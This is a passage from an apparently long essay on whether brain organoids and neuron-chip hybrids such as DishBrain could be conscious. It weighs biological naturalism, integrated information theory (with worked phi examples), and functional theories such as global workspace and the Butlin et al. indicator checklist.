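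Engineers could try to give a hybrid a stake in what it does by letting it control its own life support. Electrodes could signal the oxygen and sugar levels in the liquid to the cells, and a certain pattern of firing could speed up the pump. A culture that responded badly would starve, so the cells' survival would depend on their performance, which it does not when the task is returning a ball.

Such a system would have a basic form of self-regulation. Seth allows that a robot could have this too if it had to maintain its own energy supply and structure, though it would not produce its own parts. The hybrid would go further because its cells produce theirs. However, a loop that controls one pump is closer to a thermostat than to an animal. Seth associates experience with combining many signals from the body and the outside world to guide actions that affect survival. The hybrid would resemble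 what he describes only if it had several needs that could conflict and more than one way to meet them.

### Could a brainstem organoid feel something?

In a vertebrate, much of the work of regulating the body happens in the brainstem, and some theorists think feeling begins there:

- Bjorn Merker argued in 2007 that the upper brainstem can support consciousness without the cortex. He pointed to children born with almost no cortex who smile, laugh and show preferences.
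- Jaak Panksepp found that electrical stimulation of regions deep in animals' brains produces behaviour that looks like rage, fear or eager searching. The animals will work to turn some of this stimulation on and to turn some of it off.
- Mark Solms holds that feelings register whether the body's needs are being met, and that they arise in the upper brainstem, where a small injury can abolish consciousness.

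Critics reply that the brainstem may only keep the cortex awake, and that emotional behaviour can occur without any experience. Most of the children Merker described also had some cortex left. But if he and the others are right, most research on organoid consciousness has concentrated on the wrong part of the brain, the cortex.

Undark describes brainstem organoids in Annie Kathuria's laboratory that were about a month old and a millimetre wide. They contain human neurons of roughly the right kind but have none of a brainstem's usual connections. Unlike a brainstem in a body, an organoid in a dish receives no information about blood pressure, carbon dioxide or injury, and it sends no signals to control breathing or heart rate.

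An organoid probably also lacks the right layout. Merker's theory depends on structures in the upper brainstem that combine information about an animal's needs, surroundings and possible movements. Even if an organoid contains cell types from this region, it may not have formed these structures.

Brainstem theories do not imply that a brainstem organoid feels anything. Seth lists Solms among the theorists who explicitly require a body in an environment. Solms holds that feelings are about bodily needs, so a brainstem without a body would have nothing to feel good or bad about.

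Kirkeby-Hinrup and Stoll disagree with the brainstem theorists about which tissue matters. Mint reports that, on their theory, a creature without a cortex cannot be conscious, although they leave open whether the equivalent part of a bird's brain would be enough. Their view makes a cortical organoid the better candidate and rules out one made only of brainstem. Kathuria's assembloid, which joins brainstem tissue to other regions, would be a more useful starting point for satisfying both sides. It could also suit the life-support experiment, because some brainstem neurons respond directly to carbon dioxide.

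### Does a conscious system need the right history?

In an abstract quoted in The Good Men Project's *Sentient LLMs*, Aru, Larkum and Shine (2023) say that the evolution and development of conscious organisms "arguably have no parallels in artificial systems as envisioned today". They add that an organism's survival depends on its actions and on processes at many levels, from single cells up.

Organoids are a difficult case for this argument because their human neurons carry genes that evolved in animals with bodies to protect. The cells also develop from stem cells, following some of the same steps as in a fetus. But the organoid as a whole did not evolve. No organoid descends from earlier organoids that survived because their neurons worked well together, and researchers choose the conditions in which each one grows.

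The answer depends on why history is supposed to matter. Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and, by coincidence, producing an exact physical copy of a living person. He asked whether the copy would have thoughts. Someone who treats history as a strict condition for consciousness has to say that the copy feels nothing, even though it is physically identical to a conscious person.

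History more plausibly matters because of what it produces. Cao argues that evolution left mental functions closely tied to the body's chemistry and metabolism, which makes them hard to reproduce in another material. An exact copy would have those connections without having evolved. On this reading, an organoid's unusual history is a reason to check whether it has the right structure, but not a separate reason to deny that it is conscious.

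### Has anyone shown that these properties matter?

Functionalists can object that all four demands assume that being alive contributes to consciousness. This does not follow from the fact that brains are made of living cells, since kidneys are too. The blog post *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?* argues that it is not always clear which property animals have and computers lack, or why that property should matter.

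Functionalists support their view with a well-known thought experiment in which a person's neurons are replaced one at a time with silicon parts that respond to every input exactly as the originals did. The person's behaviour would never change. If consciousness required living neurons, it would fade or vanish at some point while the person went on talking about their experiences as before. Functionalists argue that this seems so strange that we should instead accept that silicon could support consciousness.

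Seth describes two replies. Ned Block says the argument begs the question, because if the material matters, the person's experience would change, and they might not notice. Godfrey-Smith doubts that the replacement parts could behave exactly like neurons, because metabolism, electric fields and fine details of timing all affect how a neuron responds. If the parts behaved differently, the person might too. Block's reply shows only that the biological view is consistent. Godfrey-Smith's is stronger as a point about real engineering, but it leaves open what would happen if someone did build a perfect substitute.

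Comparing consciousness with weather has a similar limit. A commenter on *contra anil seth on ai consciousness* accepts that a simulated hurricane doesn't make anyone wet, but points out that a simulated calculator really adds. Seth agrees that simulating a computation is enough to carry it out. They disagree about whether consciousness is more like adding or more like rain, and neither example shows which.

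Biological naturalists can also point out that every system known to be conscious is alive. Seth concludes that their view is "no more speculative than computational functionalism". That seems fair, but the observation gives his side little extra support, because the known conscious systems also have brains that process information in elaborate ways. These cases therefore cannot show whether consciousness depends on life, information processing or both.

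His better argument is that facts about life can explain features of experience. If feelings are part of how an organism keeps itself alive, we can understand why they are good or bad and why they prompt action. A functionalist may answer that a machine could regulate itself in the same way without being alive, but the argument still gives a reason to connect consciousness with something organisms do.

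That reason mainly supports the requirement that a system regulate a body. It gives much less support to the idea that neurons matter as a material, or that metabolism inside separate cells is enough. Body regulation is the requirement with the best argument behind it, and also the one organoids are furthest from meeting.

### Which demands does present tissue meet?

| Demand | A neural culture in an incubator | What could change this |
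|---|---|---|
| The right material | Has living neurons, but lacks much of a brain's chemistry and large-scale activity | Assembloids with more regions, and larger tissue |
| Self-maintaining cells | Met | Already met by the cells; a self-maintaining whole would need much more |
| An organism with something at stake | Not met | Control over its own life support, and eventually a body with several needs |
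| An evolutionary or developmental history | Met by the cells, but not by the tissue as a whole | A clearer account of why history matters |

Living tissue is enough for the weakest versions of biological naturalism, but many cell cultures that nobody suspects of being conscious would also meet their requirements. It is not enough for the version that Seth's arguments support best. A hybrid might come closer to satisfying that version than an organoid alone, because its electronics could connect the neurons to a body or to the systems that keep them alive. But the hybrids built so far have mostly used their electronics for games and classification tasks.

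## What does integrated information theory say about organoids and hybrids?

According to integrated information theory (IIT), a conscious system's physical parts must affect one another in a particular way, but the system need not be alive, have a body or do anything useful. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Consciousness and AI* describes the properties that matter in IIT as "neither computational nor distinctively biological". This makes the theory unusually favourable to the idea that an organoid could be conscious, but it probably rules out consciousness in the chip beneath a hybrid's neurons.

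### From experience to physical parts

Giulio Tononi, a neuroscientist and psychiatrist, proposed integrated information theory (IIT) in 2004, and his group has revised it several times. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues, 2022) lists five properties of experience and matches each to a requirement on the physical system.

| Every experience | So the conscious system must |
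|---|---|
| exists for the subject | affect itself, not just other things |
| is specific | point to one particular past state and one particular next state |
| is a single whole | do this in a way that separate parts could not |
| has definite limits | consist of a definite set of units |
| has a structure | contain smaller groups of units with their own causes and effects |

Albantakis and colleagues also considered a sense of self, mood and being in a particular place. They left these off the list because they can conceive of an experience without them. So if IIT is right, an organoid could be conscious without being sentient or having any sense of a body.

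To apply the theory, researchers describe a system as a set of units that each have a few possible states. A neuron, for example, might be "on" when it fires and "off" when it doesn't. The researchers then need to know how likely each possible next state is for every state of the whole system. To find out, they have to put the system into each state and see what follows, because it may never enter some of those states by itself.

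### Two units that copy each other

Suppose units A and B each copy the other's previous state without error, and both are on. A moment later, both will certainly still be on. To test whether the pair is one system under IIT, we "cut" a link by replacing its signal with random noise. If we cut the link from A to B, A stays on but B is on only half the time. The probability that both are on falls from 1 to 1/2.

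The loss is p × log₂(p ÷ q), where p is the probability of the expected next state in the intact system and q is its probability after the cut. Here the loss is 1 × log₂(1 ÷ ½) = 1. Albantakis and colleagues call the unit an intrinsic bit, or ibit. IIT also requires a similar calculation for the system's past and uses the lower of the two results. For this pair, they are equal.

Now change the pair so that A simply keeps its own state. B still copies A, but sends nothing back.

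| Pair | Link cut | Probability that both are on next | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B copy each other | A to B | Falls from 1 to 1/2 | 1 ibit |
| A and B copy each other | Both links | Falls from 1 to 1/4 | 2 ibits |
| B copies A, and A keeps its own state | B to A, which does not exist | Stays at 1 | 0 |

IIT measures how integrated a system is by finding the cut that makes the least difference to it. To compare large and small cuts fairly, the theory divides the loss from each cut by the number of possible links that the cut crosses. In the one-way pair, cutting the missing link changes nothing, so the pair's integrated information is zero and IIT does not treat it as one system. Marshall, Grasso and colleagues explain in *System Integrated Information* (2022) that a part with no outgoing connections does not help determine what the rest of the system does.

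In the pair that copy each other, cutting one link loses 1 ibit and cutting both loses 2. The two kinds of cut tie after division, because 1 ÷ 1 and 2 ÷ 2 are both 1. The published rule breaks ties by using the larger loss before division, so the pair scores 2 ibits.

A proposed revision would lower that score to zero. Mayner, Marshall and Tononi (2025), in *Intrinsic cause-effect power*, argue that a system must leave itself more than one possible next state, as well as making one of them more likely. A pair that copies perfectly has only one possible next state. If each unit copied correctly only 90 per cent of the time, the pair would score about 0.3 under the new rule. Neurons are unreliable enough that the revision gives no obvious reason to rule out organoids, but it shows how much a simple system's score can change between versions of IIT.

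### Which units belong to the conscious system?

The score in these examples is system integrated information, written φₛ, or "small phi". It determines which set of units is conscious. Φ, or "big phi", measures how much consciousness that set has. It is the sum of the integrated information of the smaller groups inside the set and of the overlaps among their causes and effects. Discussions of organoids often use Φ for both quantities.

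Any network contains many overlapping sets of neurons, such as all of them or all but one. Under IIT's exclusion rule, when sets overlap, only the one with the highest φₛ, called the complex, is conscious.

Marshall and colleagues demonstrated the rule with eight simulated units. Five had strong connections that formed a loop, one mainly affected itself, and two mainly affected each other. Weak links joined all three groups. The eight units split into three complexes, with a φₛ of 0.12 for the loop, 0.49 for the single unit and 0.06 for the pair. When the researchers built up the loop one unit at a time, φₛ stayed low until the fifth unit closed it. Adding any of the other three units then lowered φₛ again, because cutting their weak links made little difference to the system.

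Adding tissue therefore does not always produce a larger complex. If only a few fibres join the two halves of an assembloid, the weakest point probably lies between them, and the assembloid would contain at least two complexes under IIT. The same could happen inside a single organoid if its neurons form separate clusters.

### Why can't anyone calculate Φ for a culture?

The work grows far too fast as neurons are added. Twenty on-off neurons have about a million possible states, and for a thousand neurons the number of states is 302 digits long. Researchers would have to put the culture into each state many times, then compare every set of neurons and every way of dividing each set. DishBrain's cultures had far more than a thousand neurons, and electrical pulses are much too imprecise to set the state of each cell.

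Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues, including Seth (2026), argue in *Integrated information theory* that Φ is not well defined for real physical systems such as brains, so a faster computer would not be enough to calculate it. Their main reason is that IIT's formulas need the present state alone to fix the probabilities of what comes next. But whether a neuron fires also depends on what happened a little earlier, and describing it as simply on or off leaves this out. The formulas then have no unique answer.

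IIT also requires searching every possible scale, from parts of neurons to groups of them and from microseconds to minutes, for the one that gives the highest values. Barrett and colleagues say nobody has investigated how to do this. They also say researchers have calculated Φ only for toy networks, never for a real physical system.

Researchers therefore use simpler measures. Oizumi, Amari and colleagues (2016) proposed one in *Measuring Integrated Information from the Decoding Perspective* because they could not calculate the original Φ from neural recordings. Their measure, Φ*, is how much a system's present activity reveals about its past, minus what someone could still work out about that past by treating the parts as independent. To use this measure, the study *Neuronal connected burst cascades bridge macroscale adaptive signatures across arousal states* had to reduce its recordings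 to 100 areas, as if from a ten-by-ten electrode array, and compare activity 15 milliseconds apart.

*Decomposing past and future* applies a related method to spikes from cultures of rat brain cells. The method separates the ways parts of a network carry information from past to future. It can show that a culture's neurons share information, but it does not give the culture's Φ.

Barrett and colleagues call such measures proxies rather than approximations. Newton's theory of gravity approximates Einstein's for a rocket's path, because physicists can say how large the error could be. Gross domestic product is only a proxy for a country's standard of living, because no formula connects the two. If Φ has no defined value for a culture, nobody can say how far any proxy is from it, including the perturbational complexity index, the most successful proxy in human patients.

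The proxies also give different results from one another. Mediano, Seth and Barrett (2018), in *Measuring Integrated Information*, compared six candidate measures on simulated eight-node networks, and no two agreed consistently.

Recordings from a hybrid show only what the neurons did, but IIT depends on what they would do in every possible state. Two neurons that receive the same stimulation may fire together without affecting each other.

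### Could a small, quiet organoid be conscious?

According to IIT, almost any living culture contains at least one complex, because its neurons influence one another in both directions. The important questions are how many neurons belong to the largest complex and how much Φ it has.

Dense connections help a network integrate information because they make it hard to divide, but they are not enough for high integrated information. Marshall and colleagues studied four connected units, each of which responded differently to the others. The system's present state specified its past state with a strength of 4 ibits. When they gave one unit the same response as another, this fell to 1.5, because two different past states could now have led to the present one. A culture whose activity either dies out or spreads to every cell in a burst would have the same weakness on a larger scale. So an organoid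 with varied, organised connections would probably have more integrated information than one whose neurons all excited each other.

According to IIT, an organoid could be conscious even while none of its neurons were firing. If both units in the copying pair are off instead of on, each copies the other and stays off. Cutting a link again lowers the probability of the expected state from 1 to 1/2, so the score is the same. A silent neuron can contribute because its silence affects its neighbours differently from a spike.

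If a drug instead stopped the neurons from firing at all, they would stay off whatever their neighbours did, so cutting the links between them would change nothing and the score would be zero. A proxy based on recorded spikes would give the same result for the drugged organoid as for the silent one whose neurons could still fire.

It is hard to say what a quiet organoid would experience. IIT's proponents argue that a grid of units, each connected to its neighbours, produces a feeling of space, and that a one-way chain produces a feeling of time passing. Barrett and colleagues infer that an inactive grid would have an unchanging experience of empty space, without even a sense of time. Neurons in a flat culture tend to connect to others nearby, somewhat like a grid. If the resemblance is close enough, the culture might have this kind of experience.

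### How Owen and colleagues apply IIT to organoids

*Theoretical Neurobiology of Consciousness Applied to Human Cerebral Organoids* (Owen, Huang and colleagues, 2023) examines what three theories of consciousness imply for organoids. Matteo Grasso, a co-author, also worked on IIT 4.0.

Owen and colleagues interpret IIT as saying that an organoid is conscious if and only if it has a global maximum of Φ, which corresponds to a complex in the current version of the theory. Proponents expect the complex in a human brain to lie towards the back of the cortex, where neurons have many two-way connections. Owen and colleagues say that an organoid would not need a copy of this region, because the pattern of connections is what matters. For the same reason, they consider the network's structure more important than the number of neurons.

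Under IIT, an organoid could be conscious to a much lower degree than a person. It would feel pain only if its causes and effects were structured like those that correspond to pain in a human brain, and nobody yet knows what that structure is. Barrett and colleagues doubt that IIT can capture the capacity for suffering at all, so the theory gives little help in judging whether an organoid can suffer, which is the question that matters most for its welfare.

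Owen and colleagues also point out that a kidney organoid would be conscious if it had a maximum of Φ. They suggest that IIT's supporters must either accept this or hope to find that only cortical neurons can have such a maximum. The second option seems ruled out, since even two simple units can form a complex. Supporters could more plausibly reply that kidney cells affect one another in fewer and less varied ways than neurons do, so their complexes would be tiny, but nobody can check that claim about Φ either.

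### Why wouldn't an ordinary computer count?

Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, compared pairs of simple systems made of on-off units, in which one system was a basic computer whose stored program simulated the other exactly. The two did the same thing, but according to IIT they did not have the same experience, whatever function the computer simulated. Findlay and colleagues conclude that a computer could reproduce a person's behaviour, possibly by simulating each neuron, without reproducing their experience.

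*Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) reports that Tononi and Christof Koch, a neuroscientist who supports IIT, expect a computer to break up into many small complexes with low Φ, even while it runs a perfect simulation of a human brain. A program changes the states stored in memory but does not rewire the circuits.

The one-way pair suggests why those circuits score badly. The clock in a typical processor sends a regular signal to a huge number of circuits that send nothing back, so it can't belong to the same complex as them. Other parts of the machine communicate through narrow channels, which can be cut with little loss of integrated information.

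According to Tiny Blue Dot's project description, *estimate integrated information for computer architectures*, Findlay and colleagues' result holds however one groups the computer's components in space and time. If so, treating larger groups of components as units would not reveal a better-integrated system.

None of this is an objection to silicon. In a talk abstract, CBMM's *Is a Turing test for intelligence equivalent to a Turing test*, Koch argues that human-level consciousness in a machine requires neuromorphic computers, whose physical design is modelled on the brain.

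### Would a hybrid's chip belong to the complex?

IIT's definitions suggest that the silicon in present hybrids would not share a complex with the tissue. In the Braille experiment, the classifier received spike counts from the organoids and sent nothing back. Like the second unit in the one-way pair, it therefore could not be part of the same complex as the organoids.

DishBrain is a harder case because its loop was closed, so the whole device could have a φₛ above zero. But the neurons and chip were connected only through eight input electrodes and two motor regions, while the neurons had a vast number of connections with one another. The link between tissue and chip was probably the device's weakest point, and some part of the tissue probably had a higher φₛ than the whole. If so, under the exclusion postulate, that part is the complex and the chip is not included in it.

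IIT allows a unit to contain many smaller parts and span many time steps only if the unit is more integrated than any smaller set within it. A chip that breaks up into small complexes fails this test, so it would not help to treat the chip as one large unit that changes at the speed of a neuron.

The chip could still influence the experience from outside by stimulating the neurons, much as a lamp influences what a person sees. To join the complex, electronics would probably need many physical connections to and from the neurons, which would limit how engineers could divide work between tissue and chip.

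Exclusion also implies that if engineers slowly strengthened the link in a hybrid, the tissue would stop being conscious in its own right as soon as the φₛ of the whole device passed the tissue's. It would become part of a larger conscious system, even if its neurons were firing exactly as before. The philosopher Hedda Hassel Mørch argued in 2019 that IIT contradicts itself here, because under IIT an experience exists for its subject, yet whether it exists depends on things outside the subject. Barrett and colleagues reply that existing for the subject means only that the experience does not depend on an outside observer's point of view. That removes the contradiction, but the consequence is still hard to believe.

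### The unfolding argument

In 2019 Adrien Doerig and colleagues published an objection to IIT called the unfolding argument. Engineers can in principle replace a network that contains feedback with a longer one that has none but gives the same outputs for the same inputs over a limited time. According to IIT, the first network may be conscious but the second, as a whole, is not. Yet the two would behave identically, even when answering questions about their experiences.

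Scientists learn about other people's experiences from what those people say and do. Doerig and colleagues argue that no experiment relying on such evidence could show that IIT is right about the two networks. They conclude, in Owen and colleagues' summary, that IIT is either false or outside the domain of science. The argument also threatens recurrent processing theory if, on that theory, feedback matters in itself rather than for what it does.

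IIT's supporters accept that two systems can do the same thing and differ in consciousness, and Findlay and colleagues present this as one of their results. Albantakis and colleagues propose applying the theory first to humans, who can compare it with their own experience, and then extending it to other systems. IIT predicts which parts of the brain support consciousness and why it fades in dreamless sleep. Researchers can test such predictions on volunteers, as they have in an adversarial test against workspace theory.

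This is a reasonable answer to the charge that IIT is untestable, but it does not help much with organoids. A healthy human brain has both the physical connections and the functions they carry out, so evidence from people cannot easily show which of them consciousness depends on. An organoid could have the connections without perception, memory or speech, and this is the kind of case where evidence from people is least informative.

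Barrett and colleagues distinguish a weak and a strong version of IIT. The weak version is a search for measures that go along with consciousness in particular settings, such as the human brain under anaesthesia. The strong version is the claim that consciousness is integrated information wherever it occurs, so only this version has implications for organoids. Barrett and colleagues judge that the evidence so far fits both versions, and perhaps other theories too.

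### Does IIT find consciousness in too many places?

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson raised the best-known objection of this kind in 2014. In *Giulio Tononi and Me*, he argues that under integrated information theory, a simple circuit for correcting errors in data would be far more conscious than a person if it were large enough. The same problem arises for a plain grid of logic gates, even if all of them are off, because its Φ rises without limit as the grid grows.

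Tononi accepted that such a grid would be conscious. In the title of his reply, he advised Aaronson to "stare at a blank wall and reconsider". He argued that even an experience of blank space has a great deal of structure, since every patch of the wall is related to every other patch.

Barrett and colleagues instead propose measuring how much an experience changes and how complex its structure is, as well as its Φ. An inactive grid would have a high Φ but the lowest possible scores on the other two measures. This makes the grid less of a problem for IIT, but it changes the theory rather than defending it, because in IIT 4.0 Φ is the quantity of consciousness.

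They also argue that, under IIT, every piece of matter belongs to exactly one complex at any time, although most complexes have almost no experience. They don't consider this a serious problem, and suggest calling the simplest cases "proto-consciousness". If they are right, we learn very little from the finding that the DishBrain culture might have a Φ above zero, because the same would be true of a kidney organoid or the dish itself. To single out a brain organoid, IIT's supporters would have to show that it contains an unusually large or richly structured complex, and they can't measure that yet.

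## Could a hybrid meet the functional theories?

Under IIT, whether a hybrid is conscious depends on its physical connections, not its abilities. Under functional theories, a system is conscious if its parts together perform the right functions, regardless of whether they are made of neurons or silicon. No existing organoid or hybrid performs those functions, but engineers could in principle build each missing part from either material.

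### What a workspace does

Global workspace theory, which Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s, describes how specialised systems in the brain cooperate. These systems recognise faces, recall events and control the hands, mostly at the same time and without consciousness, but some tasks need them to work together. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (Butlin, Long and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone planning a dinner party, who may look in the fridge, remember what the guests like and imagine how a dish would taste. The workspace holds the goal and passes questions and answers between the systems.

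Butlin and colleagues divide the theory into four requirements, each of which builds on the ones before:

1. The system has several specialised parts, or modules, that can work in parallel.
2. The modules feed a workspace with less capacity than they have together, so information has to compete for a place in it.
3. Whatever enters the workspace becomes available to every module, including those that process incoming signals.
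4. What the system attends to depends on its current state, so the workspace can consult one module after another during a complex task.

In Dehaene's neural version of the theory, information enters the workspace suddenly. If a picture is too faint, the activity it triggers fades out in the visual areas. If the signal is strong enough, a widespread network of neurons "ignites" and sustains a representation of the picture. Ignition either happens or doesn't, so on this theory each perception is either conscious or unconscious. In people, the widespread activity appears about 250 to 300 milliseconds after the picture is shown.

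Some of the evidence comes from a 2018 experiment in which van Vugt and colleagues trained monkeys to look towards one place if they saw a faint target and another if they did not. Early visual activity depended on whether the target was there. Activity in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, matched the monkeys' answers, even when they reported a target that wasn't there. The prefrontal activity might reflect the decision to answer instead of the experience. But in an earlier experiment, monkeys simply watched pictures, and their prefrontal activity still matched what they were presumably seeing.

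### Monitoring perception and attention

Higher-order theorists deny that broadcast is enough for consciousness. They think information could be in the workspace and still be unconscious if the system did not represent itself as having it.

Butlin and colleagues focus on a version called perceptual reality monitoring theory, which Hakwan Lau and others defend. Visual neurons can fire because of an object, imagination, or random noise. According to the theory, a monitor in the brain tells these cases apart, and a perception becomes conscious when the monitor labels it reliable. The label must also affect what the system believes and does. This is meant to explain why experience is so persuasive. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, two equal lines still look unequal to someone who has measured them.

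Lau and Passingham tested the difference between the two theories in 2006. They masked shapes and found two conditions in which people identified the shapes equally well but said they had seen them more often in one condition than in the other. Higher-order theorists argue that if consciousness were broadcast, people should have performed better in the condition with more conscious perception. But the experiment measured only one task, so it doesn't show whether broadcast would have helped with others.

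Michael Graziano's attention schema theory requires a system to have a model of its own attention. The brain has a model of the body that helps it control movement, and Graziano thinks it has a similar model of attention. Such a model could help it anticipate a distraction and adjust in advance. The model leaves out the mechanism of attention, and this omission is supposed to explain why people feel directly and mysteriously in touch with whatever they attend to. Butlin and colleagues point out that the theory may explain only why people believe they are conscious, but they allow that it could describe what consciousness requires.

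### Acting and having a body

Several of these theories assume an agent that uses its perceptions to choose actions. Butlin and colleagues suggest a fairly modest standard for agency. The system's outputs must affect its later inputs, and it must pursue a goal and learn which outputs help achieve it. A thermostat doesn't meet this standard because its designer fixed its responses. The case for consciousness is stronger if the system can balance competing goals, as an animal does when it chooses between food and safety.

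They count a system as embodied if it has a model of how its outputs change its inputs and uses that model to perceive or to control movement. A person who turns their head, for example, does not take the room to be moving, even though the image on their eyes shifts. The body can be virtual. The Go-playing program AlphaGo was an agent, but its moves did not have the direct and systematic effects on its inputs that a body's movements have.

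### Going through the checklist

Butlin and colleagues combined these requirements with others from recurrent processing theory and predictive processing, the view that the brain constantly predicts its inputs and corrects its errors. This gave them a list of 14 indicators for assessing AI. They assume computational functionalism for the sake of the assessment and leave out IIT because the two are incompatible. They claim that a system with more of the indicators is a better candidate for consciousness, but not that any indicator is necessary or that any combination is sufficient. *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025) presents the same basic approach and allows for indicators from future theories.

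The list was written for AI, but if functionalism is true, it also applies to neurons. The ratings below apply it to single organoids and to closed-loop systems such as DishBrain and the cart-pole organoids. "Absent" means nobody has demonstrated the feature.

| Indicator | Single organoid | Closed-loop hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrence in the parts that process input | Partial: has loops, but no input | Present |
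| Organised, integrated perceptions | Absent | Absent |
| Specialised modules that work in parallel | Absent | Partial: has "sensory" and "motor" areas, but experimenters assigned them |
| Limited workspace with selective attention | Absent | Absent |
| Broadcast to all modules | Absent | Absent |
| Attention that depends on the system's state | Absent | Absent |
| Perception open to noise or expectation | Partial: has noisy activity, but no perception | Present |
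| Monitor that separates reliable perceptions from noise | Absent | Absent |
| Beliefs that follow the monitor and guide action | Absent | Absent |
| Sparse, smooth coding of sensory qualities | Absent | Partial: responses vary with stimulation, but sparse coding is unproven |
| Model of the system's own attention | Absent | Absent |
| Predictive coding of input | Absent | Absent: the evidence from DishBrain is too weak |
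| Agency | Absent | Partial: learns from feedback, but has one goal, which experimenters chose |
| Embodiment | Absent | Absent: actions change the input, but no model of this is known |

The hybrid does better than the organoid, but mostly on recurrence, parallel modules and noisy perception. Butlin and colleagues suggest that these indicators may be necessary for consciousness without making it much more likely on their own. Agency is the most significant indicator that closing the loop adds.

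Some of these ratings are open to dispute. *What Is It like to Be a Brain Organoid?* credits the DishBrain culture with a minimal attentional system because its neurons seemed to track the ball. But attention in workspace theory means selecting among competing signals, and there was only one ball to track. A better test would use two balls, only one of which mattered at any time.

The bursts that sweep through many cultures also slightly resemble ignition, since they start suddenly and reach most of the cells. Ignition, however, broadcasts particular content, and a burst has no such content if the culture produces much the same burst whatever the stimulus.

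DishBrain comes closer to embodiment than the table suggests. Its input encoded the ball's position relative to the paddle, so each movement of the paddle changed the input directly, much as turning the head changes the view. To test whether a culture had learned this relationship, researchers could sometimes move the paddle themselves. A culture with a model of its own movements should respond differently to the same change in input depending on whether its own activity caused the change.

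### Would a workspace fit in an organoid?

Owen and colleagues accept that an organoid could have a workspace without copying the human one, since the theory allows even a computer to have one. The organoid would need specialised systems, something to act as the workspace, and two-way connections. They point out that a human workspace relies on connections several centimetres long, while an organoid is only a few millimetres wide.

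Distance alone is a weak objection, because short fibres can cross a small organoid and the theory's functional requirements set no minimum length. The lack of specialised areas to connect is a more serious objection. Owen and colleagues explain that scientists recognise a specialised brain area by what a person uses it for, as when activity in Broca's area accompanies speech. An organoid doesn't speak or see, so tissue that resembles a specialised area may not do the same job. It is also unclear what information an organoid without senses would broadcast.

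Assembloids might supply the missing parts. Owen and colleagues ask whether researchers could grow a workspace and several specialised regions separately and then join them, and how many they would need. Workspace theory does not specify how many regions are needed. If one or two were enough, a very simple assembloid and some very simple machines might qualify.

They also apply the temporal circuit hypothesis, which holds that consciousness depends on a shifting balance between attention to oneself and attention to the world. Someone driving a familiar route may be lost in thought until another car cuts in front of them and their attention switches to the road. In the human brain, the default mode network supports the inward focus, the dorsal attention network supports the outward one, and the anterior insula regulates the switching. Under anaesthesia and after some brain injuries, the brain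 enters both states less often.

An organoid could in principle use different tissue for the same functions, but it would need to represent both itself and its surroundings, and to move between the two. A closed loop gives a culture some surroundings to respond to. Present hybrids give it no comparable input about itself, because their signals are about a ball or a pole. Engineers could add signals about the culture's condition, but the culture would still need the ability to use them to represent itself.

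Owen and colleagues add that the hypothesis assumes a self that is aware, which an organoid may not have. Matthew Owen has since become more sceptical. In an interview with Undark, *Why Lab-Grown Brain Cells Might Never Become Conscious*, he said that consciousness may belong to a whole subject who uses a brain, not to neural activity itself. If so, an organoid that was not a subject could never be conscious, whatever its circuits did. He compared DishBrain's learning to an algorithm learning that he likes skiing videos.

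Owen's argument needs an account of what makes something a subject. If having the right functions is enough, the argument adds no new obstacle. If it is not enough, the functional theories are false or incomplete, but his comparison with an algorithm does not show that they are.

### Does a brain need a history in a body?

Croxford and Bayne (2024), in *The Case Against Organoid Consciousness*, look for constraints that proponents of most theories should accept, rather than relying on any single theory. They argue that organoids without sensory input or motor output fail two of these constraints.

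Their embodiment constraint says that a brain has a real chance of being conscious only if it has a history of living in a body and interacting with the world. They don't claim that neurons need a body at every moment, so dreams are not a counterexample. They argue that many brain states, such as those in dreamless sleep or a seizure, do not support consciousness, and that the only brains known to produce the right states developed in bodies, which shaped their connections. They compare consciousness to reading. We can imagine a creature that can read without ever having encountered text, but we have no reason to expect one.

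They support this with evidence from people born with cataracts in both eyes, who have lasting difficulty seeing fine detail and shape if the cataracts are removed after the age of ten. People who develop cataracts as adults recover normal sight immediately after surgery, even if they had the cataracts for decades.

This is good evidence that perception needs input to develop normally, but it doesn't show that experience does. The people who had late surgery still see, though less well. The fact that every known conscious brain had a body is also limited evidence, because until recently there were hardly any brains without bodies to examine. Croxford and Bayne acknowledge that it doesn't prove their constraint, but say that it shifts the burden of proof. That seems reasonable for an organoid with no input at all, since there is little other reason to think it is conscious.

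Under Croxford and Bayne's representation constraint, only systems with representations can be conscious. Seaweed on a beach might happen to spell "dragon", but the pattern represents nothing unless something uses it as a word. In the same way, neural activity represents something only if the system can use it as a representation. Croxford and Bayne doubt that an isolated organoid could do this. A patch of its tissue might resemble the map of the body in a human cortex, but that isn't enough to make it a representation, since a 3D-printed model could resemble the map too.

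They explicitly exempt "cyborg assembloids", which are organoids joined to robots or computers. These could satisfy both constraints, but that would not settle whether they were conscious.

### Is a game a body?

A closed loop does better on representation than on embodiment. In the Braille experiment, only the classifier used the organoids' responses to identify letters. In DishBrain, activity that depended on the ball's position helped move the paddle, and the consequences changed later activity, so the activity had a use. But the decoder's rules determined which firing counted as "up", so much of the activity's meaning came from the experimenters. The case for representation would be stronger if one part of the tissue learned to use signals from another part for several purposes.

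The embodiment constraint requires a history of interaction, and DishBrain's was very short. The cells grew without a body, played for twenty minutes at a time and seemed to start afresh in each session. The cart-pole organoids lost their improvement after 45 minutes of rest. Neither system had long enough for interaction to shape its circuits as a body shapes a developing brain, so both were only minimally embodied.

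Croxford and Bayne mention that the demands of regulating a body and keeping track of an environment shape a brain. A simulated world could provide the second demand, and Butlin and colleagues accept virtual bodies under their own definition of embodiment. To take these demands seriously, researchers would have to connect the tissue to the simulation early in its development, rather than add more games to a mature culture. They would also have to keep it connected for months and give it several senses, along with movements that affected what it sensed in consistent ways.

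### Evidence from disconnected cortex

In a 2020 paper, Tim Bayne, Anil Seth and Marcello Massimini asked whether there are "islands of awareness", streams of consciousness that neither receive sensory input nor can affect behaviour. Their possible cases included organoids and the cortex isolated by hemispherotomy, an operation for severe epilepsy that disconnects much or all of one hemisphere from the rest of the brain but leaves its blood supply intact.

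Such an island would show that consciousness can continue without a working connection to a body. It would not refute Croxford and Bayne, who accept that a brain might remain conscious for a while after losing that connection. The disconnected hemisphere had years to develop inside a person.

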